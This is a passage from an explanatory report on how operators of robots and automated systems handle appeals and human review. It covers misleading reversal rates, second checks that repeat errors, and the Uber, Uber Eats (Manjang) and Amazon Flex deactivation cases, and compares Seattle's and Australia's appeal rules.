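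Explanations from the software can make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Green cites experiments in which an explanation made people trust a recommendation more, even when the recommendation was wrong. Reviewers still need the robot's reasons to check them against the site's rules, but they should read them only after watching the video, because a line such as "flagged because subject remained in restricted zone" may sound convincing even if the map is out of date.

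The case for protecting reviewers who overrule a machine is based more on common sense than on experiments. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval whenever staff overrule their software, and Green lists this among the practices researchers should evaluate. The requirement could prevent careless reversals, but if upholding a flag takes one click and cancelling it takes a page of writing, a busy agent will probably uphold too many flags. An operator could ask for reasons of the same length for either decision. The American judges' record shows, however, that freedom to overrule is not enough.

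Planted test cases are the most direct way to find out whether a reviewer catches mistakes. The operator adds cases with known answers to the reviewer's queue without saying which they are. Some must be cases the machine flagged correctly, because otherwise a reviewer who cancelled every flag would get a perfect score. If a reviewer cancels 30 of 40 wrong flags, their estimated catch rate for such mistakes is 75%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 60% to 90%.

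The results also help the operator choose the best reviewers and give reviewers feedback, which passport officers rarely get in their ordinary work. But a planted case is a fair test only if it is about as hard as a real one. Every reviewer would score well on obvious mistakes, such as a dog labelled as a trespasser. The operator should also make sure that nobody outside the review can act on a planted case. Sending a staged gun alert through the same system as real ones would be unwise after what happened in Baltimore County.

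### Why reversal rates mislead

Operators may prefer to publish their reversal rate, the share of appeals in which the reviewer cancels the decision. It is easy to calculate but is a very poor measure of how many mistakes remain.

Suppose an operator's robots raise 10,000 flags in a year, and 500 of them are wrong. The people flagged appeal against 25 of the wrong flags and 50 of the correct ones. The reviewers cancel 20 of the wrong flags and none of the correct ones. The reversal rate is 20 out of 75, or 27%, but 480 wrong flags still stand.

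Of the robots' flags, 5% are wrong, but a critic might conclude that 27% are, because reviewers overturned that share of challenged decisions. The scheme has corrected only 4% of the mistakes, but the operator might announce that reviewers upheld 73% of challenged decisions, which sounds reassuring.

The reversal rate can also stay the same while the scheme improves. Suppose the operator starts telling everyone about their flags, and ten times as many people appeal, so that reviewers see 250 wrong flags and 500 correct ones. If they still catch 80% of the wrong ones, they cancel 200 of the 750 flags. The reversal rate is still 27%, but 300 wrong flags now remain in place instead of 480.

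A falling reversal rate does not necessarily mean that the software has improved. Reviewers may have begun to defer to the software more often, or the operator may have begun restoring accounts before the cases reached a reviewer. Setting a target for reversals would be even worse, because reviewers could meet it by cancelling correct flags.

Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 flags, catch 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly cancel 10% of the correct ones. They would cancel 400 wrong flags and 950 correct ones. Among the original 75 appeals, the same reviewers would cancel 20 wrong flags and five correct ones. A larger share of the appealed flags are wrong, but most people the robots wrongly flagged never appeal.

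### What an operator should publish

The ICO, the UK regulator, cites a government survey in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). In the survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. This shows that checking is common, but not how many mistakes it catches.

Facewatch says its system is 99.98% accurate, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026), and has sent more than 50,000 alerts. About ten of those alerts would be wrong if the figure is a share of alerts, but possibly far more if it is a share of all faces scanned. Either way, the errors would not include Indge's case, because Facewatch counts that alert as correct.

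The operator in the example could publish these figures instead of its reversal rate:

| Figure | In the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | How reliable the flags are |
| Wrong flags that people appeal | 25 of 500 (5%) | Whether people know about their flags and can challenge them |
| Appealed wrong flags that reviewers cancel | 20 of 25 (80%) | How well reviewers catch mistakes |
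| Appealed correct flags that reviewers cancel | 0 of 50 (0%) | Whether reviewers cancel too readily |
| Wrong flags corrected, out of all wrong flags | 20 of 500 (4%) | How much the whole scheme achieves |

A real operator does not know how many of its flags are wrong, so it has to estimate. It can draw 400 flags at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have people outside the review team investigate each one fully. If they find that 20 are wrong, the estimate is 5%, and the true figure is probably between 3% and 7%, or roughly 300 to 700 of the 10,000 flags. The investigators won't be able to settle some cases, for instance because they can't find the passer-by to ask whether he had permission. The operator should report those separately instead of counting them as correct.

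The same team can re-examine a sample of finished appeals, including those the reviewers rejected, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Planted cases give a second estimate of how many mistakes the reviewers catch. If the reviewers do much better on planted cases than on real appeals, the planted cases are probably too easy.

The operator should break these figures down by type of decision and, where the numbers are large enough, by groups the software may treat differently, such as riders with dwarfism.

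Two more figures would cover the failures in Baltimore County and Bromley. The first is how long it takes to tell everyone who received an alert that it was cancelled, both on average and in the slowest cases. The second is the number of times staff acted on a correct alert against the wrong person. Reviewing the software's output would not reveal those mistakes, so the operator has to count them from complaints and video of its staff.

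## Why appeals that return to the same system are criticised

An appeal can correct a robot's mistake only if the second check differs from the first in a way that could expose the mistake. A check that relies on the same software, record or people will probably repeat it, and the affected person will then get the original decision back, described as "reviewed".

The best-documented examples come from platform work, where companies such as Uber and Amazon have shut drivers and couriers out of their apps. These cases involved no robots, so they are only comparisons. They resemble a robotaxi company banning a rider, except that the worker loses an income instead of a taxi service.

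### Four ways to get the same answer twice

The simplest appeal of this kind runs the same software again. If a rider appeals because an age check took him for a child, and the company feeds the same cabin video to the same program, a matching result shows only that the program gives repeatable answers. A rerun can help if something has been updated since the first decision, such as the software or the list of banned people.

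A company might instead have a second AI model check the first one's output. If a patrol robot logs "adult male, restricted area, 21:14, score 0.93", a language model could compare the entry with the site's rules and find that the courtyard was open until 10 pm that evening. But it could not tell whether the robot had placed the man on the wrong side of the boundary, because the log contains only the robot's conclusion. Giving the second model the video would help, though two models trained on similar images may share a weakness. If people with dwarfism were rare in both sets of images, both models might mistake a man with dwarfism for a child.

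An appeal to a person who sees only the system's summary has much the same problem. A support agent whose screen reads "account closed: repeated age violations" may have the power to reopen the account but no grounds for doing so. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes a similar argument about Schufa, a German credit agency. An adviser to the EU's highest court argued in 2023 that if a bank relies heavily on Schufa's score, the score is the decision and the bank's step is a formality.

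The team that runs the robot may decide appeals against the robot's flags. This team often has the whole recording and knows the robot's faults better than any outsider. But to cancel a flag, it has to admit that its robot or its settings wronged someone. Lyons and colleagues quote the law professor Margot Kaminski, who asks whether a company can provide a fair process when its interests differ from those of its users.

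### How often the second check repeats the mistake

All four arrangements have the same fault, which a short formula makes clear:

P(both checks wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first was wrong)

Suppose a robot at a gate flags 1% of innocent visitors, and a second check examines every flag. If the second check also has a 1% error rate and its errors are independent of the robot's, 0.01% of innocent visitors stay flagged (1% × 1%). If it repeats 90% of the robot's errors, 0.9% stay flagged (1% × 90%).

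| Share of the robot's errors that the second check repeats | Innocent visitors still flagged, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 900 |
| 100% (same software, same input) | 1,000 |

The second check's accuracy does not show which row applies. A check that repeats 90% of the robot's errors and makes few others could still be right about 99% of all innocent visitors, the same as the independent check. An operator could truthfully advertise "two checks, each 99% accurate" in either case.

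The same problem affects how much weight a confirmed flag deserves. In the earlier example of a face match at a gate, there were 45 true flags for every 100 false ones, so a flag had a 31% chance of being right. Suppose a second check confirms 99% of the true flags. If it is independent and confirms only 1% of the false ones, a flag that passes both checks has a 98% chance of being right. If it confirms 90% of the false ones, the chance rises only to 33%. Such a confirmation should barely change a reviewer's mind, even though it seems like independent evidence.

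The 90% figure is invented, but an operator can measure the real figure for its own system. It can collect flags that a full investigation has shown to be wrong, put them through the second check, and count how many the check upholds. If the check upholds 18 out of 20, the estimate is 90%, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

A review is rarely completely independent of the first decision, because a dark photograph is hard for any software or person to judge. New evidence is usually a better remedy than a second reviewer. For example, a rider who looked like a child in the cabin video because of a shadow can prove his age with his passport.

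### Uber's two reviewers

Four Uber drivers, three based in the UK and one in Portugal, lost their accounts over alleged fraud. They argued in an Amsterdam court that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspected fraud, which a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention and rejected the claim in 2021.

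In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced these decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side, and Uber's messages to them had given no details of the alleged fraud. It found that the employees' part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

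The other driver lost on this point because Uber had held an in-person interview before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible. This contrast is probably the most useful part of the ruling for a robot operator. Uber's process fell short even though it required two employees to agree, and a second reviewer would add little if both read the same alert. An interview lets the driver add facts that the software did not have.

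The ruling is a limited guide to appeals. Uber said its employees acted before the accounts closed, so they were involved in the decision rather than reviewing it afterwards. The court also based its decision on what Uber could prove, and did not establish how carefully the team had worked. Biber notes that the court took into account the team's location in Kraków, Poland. Distance seems a weak reason for doubt, since a distant reviewer with the full record can do better than a nearby one with only a summary.

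The court ruled against Ola, a rival taxi app, on the same day, but that case was about drivers' access to data, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. In the first round of the dispute, a Dutch court had for the first time recognised a right to an explanation of the logic behind a fully automated decision, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) reported. The Ola ruling therefore has little bearing on token reviews, but it supports drivers who need to know what they are appealing against.

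In October 2023, two drivers were still waiting for Uber to explain the automated part of their dismissals, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case. Uber had instead sent more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already found to be symbolic. The district court ruled that month that Uber owed the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

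In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, which helped with the case, the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings.

Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. In Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, the company says it has never automated permanent removals and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022, so it does not show how Uber handles appeals now.

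Uber now promises in *Fairness in the driver seat* that "a real person" evaluates every appeal, so rerunning the software would not count as an appeal. The promise would be stronger if Uber also guaranteed that this person sees the original records and had no part in closing the account.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang's night of messages

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in Oxfordshire, had to take selfies so that Uber Eats could compare them with his profile picture. On the evening of 30 April 2021, he received an email closing his account permanently for sharing it with other people. Later that night, a message told him that he had failed a face check.

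Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) gives Manjang's account of what followed. He replied that the accusation was false and that the software seemed racist, and he asked for a human to look at his photographs. Uber's staff restated the decision, told him they had passed his request to the relevant team, and then blamed "continued mismatches". The next morning, an agent assured him that Uber would never discriminate, but the decision stood and he would not get a phone call.

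After he sued, Uber gave a different explanation. It said that he had gone through 43 face checks since September 2020. He had chosen a computer check for 36 of them and passed them all. He had chosen human reviewers for the other seven, and they had rejected one photograph, in December 2020. In late April, Uber's systems detected four attempted logins whose times and places suggested that more than one person was using the account, and Uber said this triggered the closure.

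If that is right, Manjang spent the night arguing against the wrong accusation. He might have been able to explain the logins, but nobody mentioned them. Uber accepted that his complaint had gone to a support team when it should have gone to a separate review team. The support team had no access to the face-check records and sent him standard replies. Uber could not establish whether Ken had looked at anything in his "review".

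Uber reopened Manjang's account on 16 September, four and a half months later, without telling him. Its reviewers had been unable to confirm the December failure because, for privacy reasons, the selfie was no longer available. Someone later recovered the photograph, which was dark but probably showed him.

These details come from Uber's written defence, and no court has tested them. In July 2022, the judge refused to throw out Manjang's claim, partly because Uber had not yet produced documents showing what had happened. Both sides accepted that Uber had given him the wrong reasons at the time. They settled in March 2024, so the tribunal never decided whether the face software was biased (BCLP, *UK HR Two Minute Monthly*, 2024).

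Britain's equality watchdog, the EHRC, helped to pay for the case. Its chairwoman said that Manjang had been given no "clear and effective route to challenge the technology" (EHRC, *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*). Uber told the BBC that its checks include "robust human review" (BBC News, *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*).

Uber's account clears the software but is damaging to the company's own appeals process. By that account, human reviewers rejected a genuine photograph, and the complaint did not reach the team that could have found the error. A robot operator should test where complaints go as well as how reviewers handle them, for example by submitting a trial complaint and tracking it.

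### Amazon Flex and the locked gates

Stephen Normandin had delivered parcels around Phoenix for Amazon's Flex service for almost four years when an automated email ended his contract. According to Bloomberg's 2021 article *Fired by Bot at Amazon*, he said Amazon had punished him for things he could not control. Some of his deliveries were to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates were still locked.

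Normandin appealed and lost. Newshub's *Amazon drivers fired by automated emails as algorithm makes judgement calls* (2021) reports that another driver who appealed never received specific examples of what she had done wrong, and later lost her car because she could not keep up the payments. A third, Ryan Cope, did not appeal, saying, "It's you against the machine, so you don't even try."

The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans* reports that Amazon drivers had ten days to appeal. Drivers and anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that the replies seemed automated and that appeals rarely succeeded. Amazon told The Batch that its managers check the cases of drivers whose performance looks poor, and that software does not make the final decision on dismissals.

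Both accounts could be true, because a driver cannot tell whether a manager pasted a standard paragraph into an email or a program sent it. The drivers had also lost their work and chosen to talk to a journalist, so their experiences may not be typical.

But Normandin would have had the same problem whoever wrote the replies. Amazon's records presumably showed late or missed deliveries and may have been accurate, but they left out the locked gate. Any reviewer, human or machine, who looked only at those records would have upheld the decision each time. The warehouse worker who stepped around a pallet could lose an appeal in the same way if the reviewer read only the robot's log.

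Amazon Flex's *Deactivation Policy* (2025) lets the company close an account for any material violation of its terms, or for failing to meet its standards for safety, reliability, delivery quality or customer service. These grounds are so broad that a driver can hardly prepare an appeal without knowing the date and address of the alleged failure.

Appeals go unanswered on social media as well as in delivery work. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many reported difficulties, such as getting no instructions on how to appeal or no reply afterwards.

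### The case for an automated second look

Despite these failures, there is a good case for letting software recheck a decision, because it can answer within seconds, while the rider is still standing beside the car. Manjang waited four and a half months. Even a careful human review that takes two days is too slow for someone whose ride home has just been cancelled at midnight.

Software can also recheck every flag, including those that nobody appeals. The imaginary operator in the previous section raised 10,000 flags in a year, 500 of them wrong, and its human reviewers corrected only 20 because so few people appealed. Suppose an automated recheck repeats 90% of the robot's errors, as in the calculation above. If it checked all 10,000 flags, it would still correct 50 wrong ones, more than twice as many as the human reviewers. It could also correct them before anyone acted on the flags.

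Many mistakes are simple enough for an automated recheck to catch. A recheck can show that the site was open, that two people have the same name, or that the robot was using last month's list of permitted visitors. Software can apply the same rule to everyone at three in the morning, when a human agent may be tired. It also avoids having more employees watch a rider's cabin video.

Human reviewers are not always better judges than computers. According to Uber's figures, the computer accepted Manjang in all 36 of its checks, while human reviewers wrongly rejected him in one of their seven. These numbers are too small to compare the two methods, but in his case a second automated check of the December photograph might have got the answer right.

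Because software is consistent, it will probably misjudge the same person every time. A tired human agent makes scattered mistakes, so someone who tries again may get a better result.

### When an automated recheck helps

The recheck needs something the first decision lacked, ideally new evidence from the affected person, such as a passport, a work pass or the name of the guard who let them in. Without new evidence, it should at least use a different method. To check whether a man was trespassing, for example, software could compare the time he was seen with the site's door records and list of volunteers, which is more useful than running a second vision model on the same frame.

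People should also be able to reach a human without first having to persuade a chatbot. The operator should say plainly that the first reply came from software, and the deadline for asking for a human should start only after that reply. In the UK and the EU, an automated recheck cannot replace human intervention where the law gives people a right to it.

For most robots, a sensible rule would let software cancel a flag on its own but not reject an appeal. If the recheck finds that the courtyard was open, the operator can drop the accusation at once. If it finds no error in the flag, the case goes to a person, who should watch the recording before seeing the recheck's result.

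Someone who learns that a forged pass always clears a flag could abuse this rule, so a human should also check cancellations when the alleged danger is serious, such as a rifle in a car. For a disputed age check or a man sitting on a wall, correcting errors within seconds is worth an occasional wrong cancellation.

### Independent routes compared

If the operator's own review fails, an affected person may be able to take the case elsewhere. The speeds in this table are rough, except where the cases above give a figure.

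| Route | Cost to the person | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit inside the company | Free | Days | Can reverse the decision at once, if the company gives it that authority |
| Ombudsman | Usually free | Weeks or months | Varies from recommendations to binding decisions |
| Arbitration | $200 for Amazon Flex drivers in 2021 | Months | Usually a binding decision in one person's case |
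| Tribunal or court | High, unless someone else pays | Often years | Can order disclosure, compensation and daily penalties |
| Regulator | Free | About six years in Uber's case | Can fine a company and make it change its system |

A separate internal unit is the only one of these options fast enough for most robot decisions. It should report to someone other than the robots' manager, and the company should not reward its staff for upholding flags. It is still part of the company, and as Manjang found, such a unit is useless if complaints do not reach it.

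An ombudsman is an outside official who investigates complaints. In the UK, bank customers can use the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. A similar scheme could suit robots well, because several operators could share its cost and its technical experts. It could also accept complaints from passers-by, who have no contract with the operator.

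Arbitration normally depends on a contract, so it is more relevant to a rider or a courier than to someone a robot encounters in a courtyard. The fee is modest compared with the loss of a job, but is hard to justify over a lost taxi ride. Hearings are usually private, so one driver's win may not help other drivers with the same problem.

Tribunals and courts have much more power, but few people can use them without help. Manjang filed his claim against Uber Eats in October 2021, with funding from the equality watchdog and his union. According to Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023), the file for one preliminary hearing ran to 847 pages. The tribunal had set aside 17 days in November 2024 for the full hearing, three and a half years after he lost his account.

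A regulator can make a company fix the process for everybody, which a single appeal rarely achieves. But the Dutch fine, which followed a 2020 French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, does not compensate any of them. Sterling reports that a digital rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### Seattle and Australia

Seattle's government is one of two that have written specific rules on appeals for people who work through apps. Its App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, which took effect on 1 January 2025, requires companies to investigate fairly before they close an account, to have a human review the decision, and to give the worker the records behind it. Workers normally get 14 days' notice and can challenge the closure within the company. The city's Office of Labor Standards enforces the rules.

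Australia lets gig workers appeal to a body outside the platform. Since 26 February 2025, eligible workers have been able to challenge a deactivation they consider unfair at the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, which can order the platform to reopen the account. The Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code describes a fair process, including a warning, reasons, and a chance to respond to a human. Workers generally need six months of regular work on the platform and must apply within 21 days.

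The two models fix different weaknesses. Seattle's rules would have let Normandin see which deliveries counted against him before he wrote his appeal, while Australia's would have let him ask someone outside Amazon whether a locked gate was his fault.

A robot operator could copy both by sending the recording with every serious decision and paying for an outside body to hear unresolved appeals. Advance notice would be harder to copy, because a site can give 14 days' notice of a permanent ban, but a patrol robot that tells a man to leave has already acted. Neither law helps riders or passers-by, who would need a separate scheme.

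### Questions that reveal whether an appeal was independent

An affected person, a regulator or a journalist can learn a good deal by asking the operator these questions:

- Who decided the appeal, and did they take part in the original decision? "Our team" is not an answer.
- Whom does the reviewer report to? If it is the manager responsible for the robot's performance, the reviewer has a reason to uphold its flags.
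- What did the reviewer examine first, the recording or the robot's label?
- What did the second check use that the first did not? If the operator cannot name a new fact, a different method or a person with access to the recording, the appeal probably repeated the original decision.
- Does the reply deal with the person's own argument? A letter to Normandin that never mentioned the gates would suggest that nobody had considered them.
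- Has the reason stayed the same? A change from "account sharing" to "face mismatch" to "unusual logins" suggests that the people who replied did not have the record.
- If software did the recheck, how many known errors has it been tested on, and how many did it repeat?
- Could the reviewer have reversed the decision alone, and when did they last reverse a similar one?
- Where can the person go next, and who pays for and controls that body?
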